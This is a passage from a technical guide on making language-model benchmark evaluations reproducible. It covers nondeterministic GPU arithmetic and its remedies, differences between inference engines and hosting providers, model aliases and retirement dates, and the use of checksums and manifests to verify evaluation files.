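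With all three changes in place, the 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

In a separate test, Thinking Machines measured how much deterministic kernels slow down vLLM, an inference engine that loads a model and generates its outputs. A server with one GPU ran Qwen3-8B and produced 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The company had put little effort into speed, so a well-optimized deterministic mode might be faster. Khan and Kumar R cite a later estimate from the developers of the LLM-42 system that batch-invariant kernels add up to 56% overhead.

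LLM-42 is designed to avoid most of that slowdown. It generates tokens with the fast kernels, recalculates them in a fixed order, and discards any that do not match. Khan and Kumar R tested a similar idea, in which the software recalculates only the tokens that are nearly tied. This barely helped on its own. With it, 58 of 100 replies differed from the version generated one token at a time, compared with 61 without it, because the recalculation used a cache that already contained rounding errors from the faster passes. Rebuilding the cache before recalculating made all 100 replies match, but required running the model about seven times per token instead of once.

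They also tested making every pass the same size, whether or not the software was guessing tokens ahead. Replies with and without guessing then matched on all 100 prompts, and with guessing the model ran only 0.75 times per token. But 66 of the 100 replies differed from those of the original one-token-at-a-time version. Different ways of fixing the order of the arithmetic give different results, so replies can be expected to match only between runs that fix it the same way.

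### Using more precise arithmetic

Another remedy leaves the order alone and makes the rounding errors smaller. Yuan and colleagues ran two reasoning models and two ordinary ones with greedy decoding on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. They used every combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA's A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, which makes 12 configurations, and repeated the whole test in BF16, FP16 and FP32. These are the standard deviations of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on the 30 problems of AIME'24 and the 500 of MATH500:

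| Model | AIME'24: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (ordinary) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

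The 9.15 points of variation for the DeepSeek-Qwen model are about as much as random sampling could produce on 30 problems. Twelve runs give only a rough estimate, but greedy decoding in BF16 does not seem to have made this model's score any more repeatable across machines than sampling would. The standard deviation of its reply length on a single problem averaged about 9,200 tokens in BF16 and zero in FP32. FP16 was usually steadier than BF16.

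A model's score can stay the same even when its text changes. In FP32, a sixth of the Llama model's replies to AIME'24 still differed between configurations, but its accuracy never changed. For the DeepSeek-Qwen model on MATH500, the appendix reports that replies differed on 5.8% of the problems in FP32, while the main text gives 2.2%. On the hardest programming problems, the figures for the two reasoning models were 24% and 30%. Smaller numerical errors change fewer tokens, but a reply of many thousands of tokens may still contain a near-tie between two tokens that a small error can reverse.

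FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs compared with BF16. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, released as an add-on for vLLM. It stores the model's weights in BF16, converts each one to FP32 just before using it, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. The conversion is exact because FP32 can represent every BF16 number. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32 but still uses the slower 32-bit arithmetic. In Yuan and colleagues' test, fewer than 3.4% of replies differed between configurations.

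Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The reasoning models' average scores over 16 runs of AIME'24 had standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.7 points across six configurations in BF16. They attribute this mostly to limited precision, but chance alone gave a standard deviation of 1.4 points in the average of 16 runs in the earlier 30-item example. Changing the hardware, like changing the date in the prompt, has much the same effect as changing the seed. An evaluator who averages repeated samples and reports the usual error bar has therefore allowed for most of this variation.

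### Where the two explanations disagree

Thinking Machines and Yuan et al. agree that outputs vary because rounding depends on the order of additions, but they disagree about what changes that order. Yuan et al. say it depends on how the GPU schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines quotes that passage from their preprint as an example of the popular explanation it rejects. It says the order is fixed for any given batch and changes only when the batch does.

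Two repeated tests suggest that thread timing is not the main cause. If it were, repeating a run on the same machine with the same batch should sometimes give a different result, but the results matched both in the repeated matrix multiplication and in the 60 replies that Khan and Kumar R generated twice. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues cannot settle the question because its 12 configurations all differ from one another in hardware or batch size, and either can change the order of calculation even if thread timing has no effect.

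Timing does matter in some software, though. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) reports an example in the inference engine LMDeploy. When two tokens have exactly the same score, the PyTorch library always picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, but LMDeploy's choice is arbitrary because it depends on the timing of parallel threads. Exact ties are more common than one might expect because 16-bit formats can represent so few values.

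Pape and colleagues also processed one request at a time, which rules out effects from batch size and server load, and repeated each test 12 times with greedy decoding. On GPQA-Diamond, each model's score was the same every time with the engine SGLang. With vLLM, the scores of three Qwen3 models varied, by as much as ±2.6 points for the largest reasoning model. Prefix caching might explain this variation, since vLLM turns it on by default and processes a prompt differently if it is already in the cache.

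The disagreement affects which remedy to choose. Batch-invariant kernels remove the variation if only the batch changes, but they do not prevent variation from a race between threads elsewhere in the software. FP32 reduces the effect of a changed order of operations, whatever caused the change, but does not eliminate that effect.

### What happens when the inference engine changes?

Someone repeating an evaluation may well use a different inference engine. Pape and colleagues compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with the reference software, Hugging Face's transformers library. They ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using the same GPU, FP16 arithmetic, greedy decoding and preformatted prompts.

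The largest gap was 16.6 points, between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's GSM8K scores of 78.5% with transformers and 61.9% with Ollama. The main causes were Ollama's prompt handling and default settings, not rounding. Ollama added an extra token to the start of the prompt, even in the mode that is supposed to send the prompt unchanged, and removing that token raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty by default, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. This penalty suits mathematics poorly because solutions have to repeat the same numbers, and switching it off raised the score by 11.7 points. LMDeploy also added the extra token for this model, and removing it raised the score from 73.5% to 78.2%, the same as with SGLang and llama.cpp.

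Once the prompts and settings matched, smaller differences remained. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, turning off prefix caching raised the same model's score by 3.5 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points, or one question, in llama.cpp. Changing LMDeploy to break ties the way PyTorch does lowered the score by 3.5 points. Turning off CUDA graphs, which record a series of GPU operations and replay them as a unit, changed scores by up to 1.5 points. None of these changes consistently helped or hurt. Pape and colleagues could not trace the drift to any one layer of the model. Small differences built up from layer to layer until a different token ranked first.

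The five models ranked in the same order as with transformers in 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA-Diamond, where the DeepSeek model answered one more question correctly than Qwen3-4B. With transformers, it had answered five fewer.

An evaluator who gets a very different score on a new engine should therefore check the exact tokens sent to the model and the engine's default settings before blaming the arithmetic. Batch-invariant kernels and FP32 would not have corrected either of Ollama's defaults.

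### What each remedy leaves uncovered

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still change the output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time on the same machine | Changes in batch size | Prefix caching, races between threads, a new GPU type or software version | Much slower, because most of the GPU sits idle |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Changes in batch size and in how the engine divides up a prompt | A new GPU type or software version, and possibly a different number of GPUs | 42 seconds instead of 26 in the vLLM test |
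| FP32 | Most changes caused by batch size or by the type and number of GPUs | Very close ties, especially in long replies | About twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| LayerCast | Much the same as FP32 | Much the same as FP32 | A third less memory than FP32, with the same 32-bit arithmetic |
| The same engine, version and settings | Different defaults and different kernels | Changes in batch size | The evaluator has to keep old software working |

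Thinking Machines warns that a calculation that always gives the same result on one system may give a different result on another GPU or version of PyTorch. A deterministic mode therefore does not guarantee that a laboratory with newer hardware can reproduce a reply word for word. FP32 offers some protection, since Yuan and colleagues saw few differences between two GPU types when using it, but they did not test other software versions or models with more than 8 billion parameters. Combining FP32 with batch-invariant kernels should in principle give exact repeats on one system and close agreement between systems, but it has the drawbacks of both.

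Pape and colleagues ask the developers of inference engines to offer a slower, strictly reproducible mode alongside the fast one. Evaluators need to use such a mode from the first run. If they turn it on only for a rerun, all later reruns will agree with each other, but evaluators can't recover the order of additions in the original run if nobody recorded its batches.

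## What can be repeated when another company hosts the model?

Only people who run the model themselves can use batch-invariant kernels and 32-bit arithmetic. Many well-known models are available only through an API, which lets an evaluator's software send requests to the host's servers. The host then controls everything between the request and the reply, including the inference engine and the hardware. It may quantize the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits to save memory. Other customers' requests change the batches. The host may also add instructions to the prompt or run safety filters that block some requests and replies.

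The evaluator still controls the benchmark items, the wording of the prompt, any settings the host accepts and the model name in the request, though the same name may not always refer to the same model.

### What a model name refers to

A model snapshot is one fixed version of a model, while an alias is a name that the provider can later point to another version. A rerun needs the snapshot, but the two can look much the same:

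| Name in the request | Provider | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | Anthropic | One snapshot, now retired |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | Anthropic | An alias for the newest dated snapshot of version 4.5, retired with it |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | Anthropic | One snapshot, although the name has no date |
| gemini-3.5-flash | Google | A stable model, which "usually" does not change |
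| gemini-flash-latest | Google | The newest Flash release, whichever that is |
| gemini-3.7-flash | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, since 8 October 2026 |

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation, and that each undated name since then refers to a single snapshot. Evaluators who use one of the older aliases can look up which snapshot it refers to with the request described in Anthropic's *Get a Model*. They have to do this at the time of the run, because the alias may later point to a different snapshot.

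OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents snapshots as a way to keep a model's performance and behaviour consistent, but it lists only one, gpt-6-astra, which has no date in its name. Earlier OpenAI models also had dated names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07.

Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" name. The last row of the table differs because it concerns a specific version. When Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, it began automatically routing requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone who repeats an old test of 3.7 Flash today is therefore testing 3.8 Flash, and may not notice because the request still succeeds. Anthropic's API returns an error for a retired model, which is less convenient for customers but safer for anyone checking a score.

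A snapshot also fixes only part of the system. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a snapshot's name constant but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. For example, a stricter classifier could block cybersecurity benchmark items that the model used to answer, which would lower the score even though the weights were the same.

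### Seeds, fingerprints and temperature

In 2023 OpenAI tried to make hosted outputs more repeatable by letting evaluators set a seed and by returning a code, called a system fingerprint, with each reply. OpenAI said the fingerprint identified the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. If a rerun gave different text and a different fingerprint, a change at OpenAI's end was a likely explanation.

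Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, warns that replies often vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same. Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to repeat a reply when the seed is fixed.

OpenAI is now phasing out both features. Its older guide, *Advanced usage*, recommends them for "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, but its reference page, *Create chat completion*, marks both as deprecated. The example reply from GPT-6.2 Astra on that page contains no fingerprint. OpenAI recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports finding no way to set a seed in Responses.

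Providers are also removing the temperature setting. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as removed from the API version dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes them. Earlier versions reject non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless reasoning is turned off, which is not possible with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. According to the developer Vincent Schmalbach, Google's documentation states that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three settings and that future generations will reject them.

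An ignored setting is worse for the evaluator than a rejected one, because the run record may show a temperature of zero when the model was sampling at the provider's default. A reader would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model used greedy decoding.

Evaluators cannot request greedy decoding for these models, so they have to sample repeatedly and report error bars. In the same guide, OpenAI also tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities. Without those probabilities, evaluators cannot see whether two tokens were nearly tied, or score a multiple-choice item by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers.

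### How much do hosts of the same model differ?

Several companies often host the same open model, so evaluators can compare hosts. Epoch AI ran GPT-OSS 120B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2 on GPQA-Diamond, changing only the host and averaging four runs per host. Scores differed between hosts for every model, more for some models than for others. Epoch AI considers the choice of host the largest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models.

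Some difference between hosts would appear by chance. If the average $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.10, as in the earlier examples, the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points for the mean of four runs of 198 questions and 1.6 points for the difference between two hosts. Sampling could easily explain a gap of two points, but a gap of five would be hard to explain that way.

Part of a gap in scores between hosts can come from failed requests rather than worse answers. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. If a model would get 80% of the questions right but 5% of the requests never produce a reply, its score under this rule is 76%. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send, substantially lowered the scores of several hosts this way. Epoch AI used this rule only for this comparison, and normally makes sure that no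 errors remain in the scores on its public benchmarking hub.

Other faults did affect the replies. Some hosts returned empty or unfinished text before reaching the token limit, and some applied a lower limit than they advertised. Hosts also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI notes that new models often launch with bugs that are fixed over time, so a rerun a few months later could score higher with the same weights.

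The evaluator's choice of interface can also change the score. Epoch AI cites developer MiniMax's report that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one copied from OpenAI. OpenAI reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rise by up to 3% with its Responses interface instead of its older one.

The cause of a gap is hard to find from outside. Pape and colleagues surveyed inference software and found 51 managed hosting platforms, all of them proprietary. Their experiments on their own hardware suggest how much the choice of engine alone can change results. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave a different answer with Ollama than with the reference software on 27% of GSM8K questions. In a separate safety test, the same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards varied by 8.9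 points between engines. Ollama's unusual defaults explain much of the first result, but a hosting company's customers can't inspect or switch off the company's defaults.

### Detecting a degraded deployment

Before a full run, an evaluator can send the host a small set of items and compare the results with the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, recommends this check and advises evaluators to investigate any substantial discrepancy.

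The guidance suggests using the evaluator's exploratory set of perhaps two to five items. That is enough to reveal empty replies or a broken chat template, but not a moderate loss of accuracy, because with five items each answer changes the score by 20 percentage points.

A better check uses a larger fixed set and saved results on the same items from a deployment the evaluator trusts. Suppose the set has 50 items and each deployment answers every item four times. With an average $p_i(1-p_i)$ of 0.10, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

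$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{200} + \frac{0.10}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 percentage points. A drop of 10 points would stand out clearly, but a drop of 3 points would not. To make a 3-point drop equal to two standard deviations, the evaluator would need about 900 replies from each deployment. Comparing the 50 items with a published average for the whole benchmark is less precise, because those items may be easier or harder than the rest.

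Evaluators can compare reply length as well as accuracy. Pape and colleagues found that on GPQA-Diamond, the DeepSeek model's replies were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter with Ollama than with the reference software. A difference that large would be visible in a handful of replies. The share of empty replies and the reasons replies ended are just as easy to check.

The developer's own API is the obvious reference, since the developer knows how the model should run. But Epoch AI notes that it often protects data less well than other hosts, which makes it a poor choice for a benchmark whose questions must stay secret. Some methods detect quantization directly, but they require a correctly configured local copy of the model, knowledge of the host's inference engine and access to settings such as the seed, which not every host offers.

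### When the provider retires the model

Providers of closed models regularly withdraw old ones to free capacity for new ones. These are some recent and upcoming dates from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Model | Notice given | Access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
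| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI's stated minimum is six months for generally available models, three months for specialized variants and as little as two weeks for previews, with exceptions for safety or compliance. But OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

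A company can retire a model soon after researchers test it. The GPT-4.1-Mini model that Faghih and colleagues ran twice for their 2026 study shuts down on 14 January 2027. GPT-5.1, whose scores Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tracked for a week in December 2025, shuts down in April 2027. After those dates, nobody can test through the standard API whether the models still behave as reported.

Once the provider retires a model, the saved outputs are the only evidence that anyone can grade again, so the evaluator should keep a copy outside the provider's systems. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026, so results stored only there may also be lost.

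Researchers may still be able to use a model after it is retired. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so a model may remain available there for longer, though on a different deployment. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they are studying. It has committed to preserving the weights long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but has set no date.

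### What open weights make possible

Anyone with a copy of an open model's weights can keep that copy after every host has dropped the model. For a study like Sarkar's, which lost half of its hosted endpoints, archived weights would let researchers test those models again, though not the particular deployments that Sarkar measured.

The weights are useless without software that can load them, and that software may no longer be maintained. Pape and colleagues surveyed 200 inference engines in January 2026 and found that 44 had received no updates to their main code for six months. These included 43 of the 121 engines that users can run themselves, or more than a third. An evaluator who archives a model should therefore also keep the engine, its settings, the chat template and the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens.

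Hardware is the other constraint. Pape and colleagues could run models of up to 30 billion parameters on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen3 235B takes up about 470 gigabytes, so its parameters alone need at least six GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A small laboratory may therefore have the model's files but still need a hosting company to run them.

### What to record for each hosted request

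Evaluators cannot control what happens on the provider's servers, but they can save what the provider reports about each request. Providers use different field names, and some do not return every field.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model name sent and model name returned | An alias or a redirect may have supplied another model |
| Host, and any service that passed the request on | Hosts differ, and an intermediary can lose a setting |
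| API version and all settings sent | The version may determine whether the API accepts a temperature |
| Date and time | They can link a change in the replies to an update, a fault or a date in the prompt |
| Request ID | It identifies the request if the evaluator reports a problem to the host |
| Fingerprint, if the host returns one | It can reveal a change in the host's system |
| Service tier returned | OpenAI may process a request in a different tier from the one requested |
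| Stop reason and token counts | They help separate finished replies from cut-off or empty ones |
| Every error, timeout and retry | Missing replies can lower a score, and retries can raise it |

Retries need particular care because they can give a model extra attempts at hard questions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in half of its attempts and reasons until the request times out in the other half. With up to three retries, its chance of a correct answer rises from 50% to 94%. The evaluator should decide before the run which errors justify a retry and how many retries to allow, and should save the failed attempts alongside the successful ones.

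## How do checksums show that the same files were used?

Anyone who reruns a benchmark from archived files needs to know that they are the originals. Files can change without anyone noticing. A maintainer may correct a reference answer, a download may stop early, or a text editor may change the line endings. A checksum, a short value computed from a file's bytes, lets the recipient check for such changes without a second copy of the file.

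### What one added newline does

SHA-256 is a widely used cryptographic hash function. It reads a file in 64-byte blocks and mixes each block into a 256-bit running value, so every byte affects the result. The result, called a hash, is usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). The same bytes give the same hash on any computer.

Suppose a file of reference answers contains a single character, the digit 1. Many text editors add a newline when they save a file, which is easy to miss on screen:

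| File contents | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b |
| 1 and a newline | 4355a46b19d348dc2f57c046f8ef63d4538ebb936000f3c9ee954a27460dd865 |

Adding one byte to a file changes its whole hash, so a mismatch shows that the files differ, but not where or by how much.

There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash, but nobody is known to have found two with the same SHA-256 hash. With MD5, an older function, people can create such pairs and later swap one file for the other. The file-listing format of CFDE, a US programme for sharing biomedical data, accepts both but lists SHA-256 as preferred and MD5 as deprecated.

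A checksum is useful only if its label names the right hash algorithm. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), which defines a standard format for describing machine learning datasets, includes two sample checksums labelled "sha256" that have only 32 digits, the length of an MD5 hash. A program that compared them with real SHA-256 hashes would reject the correct files.

### Why hash items as well as files?

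If a maintainer corrects one of ChartQA's 2,500 reference answers, the hash of the dataset file changes. With a separate hash for each item, a checker can find the changed item and confirm that the other 2,499 are the same. File hashes may also change when every item is the same. TensorFlow's *Datasets versioning* allows a patch, the smallest kind of update, to store a dataset differently on disk as long as programs still read the same data.

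To hash an item, software first has to serialize it, which means writing its fields out as a sequence of bytes. The same chart item can be written in more than one way:

```json
{"question": "How many books did the library lend in March?", "answer": 250}
{"answer": 250, "question": "How many books did the library lend in March?"}
```

Most programs treat two copies of an item as the same if only the order of their fields differs, but the bytes differ, so the hashes do too. Adding a space or writing 250 as 250.0 also changes the hash. Item hashes are therefore comparable only if everyone uses the same rules for field order, spacing, number format and text encoding.

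lm-evaluation-harness saves three hashes with each logged answer: one of the item, one of the prompt and one of the reference answer. In a 2025 copy of its code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the software writes the item with fixed indentation but does not sort its fields. If a maintainer reorders the dataset's columns, every item hash can change even though no question has.

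The other two hashes help find the cause. If the prompt and reference hashes still match, the change did not affect the text the model read or the answer the grader expected. If only the prompt hash has changed, the likely cause is the template or the examples in the prompt. If only the reference hash has changed, someone has changed the reference answer, and rescoring the saved outputs is enough.

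*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format and public database for evaluation results. Its item hash combines the prompt and the reference answer, so researchers can match items even when two sources number them differently. Software that joins fields before hashing needs to mark where each one ends. Otherwise "Item 2" with the answer "50" and "Item 25" with the answer "0" produce the same text and the same hash.

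Lighteval, an evaluation framework from Hugging Face, also combines the item hashes into one hash for each task, as described in Hugging Face's *Logging*. A checker can compare these first and look at individual items only if the combined hashes differ.

### What goes into a manifest

A manifest lists every artifact used in a run, with its version and checksum.

| Artifact | What to record | What a change can do |
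|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Revision and a hash of each file | Alter questions or reference answers |
| Images or audio | Hashes of the source file and of the version sent to the model | Remove detail the model needs |
| Prompt template | File hash | Alter every prompt |
| Model weights | Revision and a hash of each file | Replace the model with an updated or quantized one |
| Tokenizer | Hashes of its files and of the chat template | Turn the same text into different tokens |
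| Evaluation code | Git commit and any edits not yet committed | Change how the software runs the benchmark |
| Container image | Digest | Bring in different software libraries |
| Grader | Commit or file hash, and its settings | Change verdicts on the same outputs |
| Raw outputs | File hash and number of rows | Add, remove or alter answers |

An evaluator who uses a model through an API cannot hash its weights and can record only the model name and whatever else the provider returns.

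Recording the code commit matters because frameworks can implement the same benchmark differently, and a hash of the dataset alone would not show this difference. Batzner and colleagues cite two published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, and attribute the gap to the evaluation framework.

A container image packages a program with the libraries it needs. People usually refer to an image by a tag such as "latest", which the publisher can later attach to a different image. An image's digest is a hash of its contents, so it always refers to the same image. The digest does not cover the GPU or its driver, so the evaluator has to record those separately.

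Images need two hashes, one of the source file and one of the image the model receives, because the two may differ. MedVision's *Running evaluations*, the guide to a tool for testing models on medical images, describes an option that resizes every image before inference. Suppose the vertical axis of the library's bar chart runs from 0 to 500 and is 1,000 pixels tall. The difference between 240 and 250 is 20 pixels. If the software shrinks the axis to 100 pixels, the difference is 2 pixels, and the model may no longer distinguish the two values. The source file's hash is the same whether or not the software resizes the image.

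Saving an image in another format changes the file hash even if every pixel stays the same, so an evaluator may also want to hash the decoded pixels. With a hosted model, evaluators can hash only the image they send, which the provider may then resize on its servers. The same applies to audio, which software often converts to a different sampling rate.

The prompt hash in lm-evaluation-harness covers only text, so the same question about two different charts could produce the same hash. The harness's *Entry Points* describes a separate setting that hashes the images in the logs of multimodal runs.

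A short manifest for the chart benchmark might look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight digits:

```yaml
run: library-charts-2026-12-01
dataset:
  revision: 4e1f0c92
  test.jsonl: sha256:9c41d7e0
images:
  march.png (source, 1600x1200): sha256:71b2a05f
  march.png (sent, 800x600): sha256:e80c3d16
prompt_template: sha256:2fd96b84
model:
  revision: b07a5e31
  weights.safetensors: sha256:c5138fa9
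tokenizer.json: sha256:06e7bd42
code:
  commit: 8d3f912a
  uncommitted_edits: none
container: sha256:f14a60c7
grader:
  file: sha256:5ab8e293
  tolerance: 0.05
outputs:
  file: outputs.jsonl
  rows: 2500
  sha256: 3790cde1
```

A real manifest should contain the full hashes, because someone could deliberately make a different file whose hash has the same eight digits. The evaluator can then hash the manifest itself and print that one hash next to the score. Anyone who receives the manifest can check it against the printed hash, and then check each file against the manifest.

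### Checksums compared with version numbers and commits

| Identifier | What it refers to | Can the files change while it stays the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | A release, as its maintainers define it | Yes, if they do not raise the number |
| Branch, such as "main" | The newest commit on that branch | Yes, with every update |
| Git commit | One state of all the files in a repository | No |
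| SHA-256 hash | The bytes of one file | No |

Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, computes a commit's identifier from the files and from details such as the author, the date and the previous commit. Two repositories with identical files can therefore have different commit identifiers. A commit also omits the evaluator's uncommitted edits and any data that the program downloads while it runs.

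Hugging Face stores models and datasets in Git repositories, where a revision can be a commit, a branch or a tag. A tag normally stays with one commit, but the owner can move it. Only the commit reliably identifies the same files later. Yet the example in lm-evaluation-harness' documentation loads a model with "revision=main", which loads the newest version at the time.

The *Task Configuration Reference* for lm-evaluation-harness lists a field for a dataset's name on Hugging Face but no dedicated field for its revision. Evaluators can pass the revision to the dataset loader as an extra argument, but if they don't, a rerun may use different items from the original. The framework adds its own Git commit and details of the software environment and tokenizer to the results.

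A hash can't show whether a change matters. Correcting a typo in a file's description changes its hash as thoroughly as replacing all the answers. Version numbers can provide this information if the maintainers follow clear rules. In semantic versioning, a version has three parts, such as 2.1.3, called major, minor and patch. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work in a command line, uses them to determine what to do with old results, as explained in Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*:

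| Part that increases | What changed in the task | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Nothing that meaningfully affects scores | Reuse them |
| Minor | The grader, if it runs in a separate container from the agent | Rescore the saved files |
| Major | The agent's environment, in a significant way | Rerun the task |

The benchmark's version number increases by the largest version change among its tasks, but only the affected tasks need new runs or grades. This could save a lot of computing, since a typical task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines.

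Other projects define the parts of a version differently. In TensorFlow's scheme, a minor version adds information to each record without changing the existing data, so old results may not need rescoring. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, which covers more than 200 tasks for the Inspect framework, uses a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change to the data, prompt, scoring or settings could make results incomparable, and the letter changes when old commands may stop working. If two logs have different numbers, a reader cannot tell from the numbers whether rescoring would be enough to make them comparable. In lm-evaluation-harness, task authors should raise the version after any breaking change and note the reason in a changelog, according to the project's *Your First Task*.

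All these schemes depend on someone noticing that a change matters, so Croissant combines a version number with file checksums, which are optional but strongly recommended for versioned datasets. Files that are still growing are an exception. If a dataset of share prices has one file per year, MLCommons recommends checksums for the finished years but not for the current one, because each daily update would cause an error. Adding new prices does not change the version number either, so an evaluator has to save a copy of the data or at least limit it to a fixed range of dates.

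### How correcting FrontierMath changed its scores

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. It has four levels of difficulty, called tiers, and originally had 350 problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the organisation released a second version under the same name with "v2" added:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Problems in v2 |
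|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

The changes affected 147 problems, or 42% of the original benchmark. According to posts by Epoch AI collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, all the models' scores rose but their ranking stayed broadly the same. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, infers that the errors had mostly caused the grader to reject correct answers. That fits the rise in scores, although removing problems can also raise them. For example, a model that solved 30 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems would have scored 60%. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems, its score would rise to 70% with the same 30 correct answers.

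A reader who compares an old model's score on the first version with a new model's score on the second would therefore overestimate the progress between them. An evaluator with item hashes could find the 203 unchanged problems and compare the models on those. The evaluator can also rescore the old outputs for problems where only the reference answer changed, but has to run the old model again on problems where the question changed.

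FrontierMath had also changed before. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's o3 on it in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, far below the result OpenAI had announced in December. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that the number of problems in the benchmark had changed by then, and that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model. Manifests for both runs would have shown both differences, but not how much each contributed to the gap.

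### What a matching checksum cannot show

Copies of a flawed file all have the same hash, so a matching checksum does not mean the data are right. The first version of FrontierMath would have passed every checksum comparison despite its errors. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes other problems in benchmarks, including wrong labels, ambiguous questions and a grader that rejected "$5.00" when the reference answer was "$5".

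A checksum also cannot show which model produced the outputs. Someone could write 2,500 answers by hand, save them as a model's outputs and compute a valid hash. The hash would show only that nobody changed the file afterwards. Showing where the answers came from requires other evidence, such as a rerun or the provider's records.

Even that limited assurance depends on where the evaluator keeps the hash. If the outputs and the manifest are in the same folder, anyone who can edit the outputs can also edit the manifest to match. To prevent this, the evaluator can publish the manifest's hash somewhere they cannot alter it. The database that Batzner and colleagues run does not allow changes to accepted records and handles errors through separate corrections and retractions.

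A checksum also cannot restore a lost dataset. A 256-bit hash contains too little information to reconstruct the file, but it can confirm that a copy found later is genuine.

### Committing to a test set without revealing it

Evaluators often keep test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. Outsiders then cannot check whether an evaluator changed the questions after seeing the results. The evaluator can make this checkable by hashing the test file before the first run and publishing the hash with a date. An auditor who later receives the file can hash it again and confirm that it is the same one.

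A hash hides a file's contents only if nobody can guess them. Suppose the evaluator publishes a hash of each reference answer, and one of the hashes is 6b86b273…, as in the earlier example. Anyone can hash the whole numbers from 0 to 10,000 in a fraction of a second and find that the answer is 1. A multiple-choice question may have only four possible answers to try. An evaluator who removes the questions and answers from a log before sharing it should also remove the reference hashes that lm-evaluation-harness adds.

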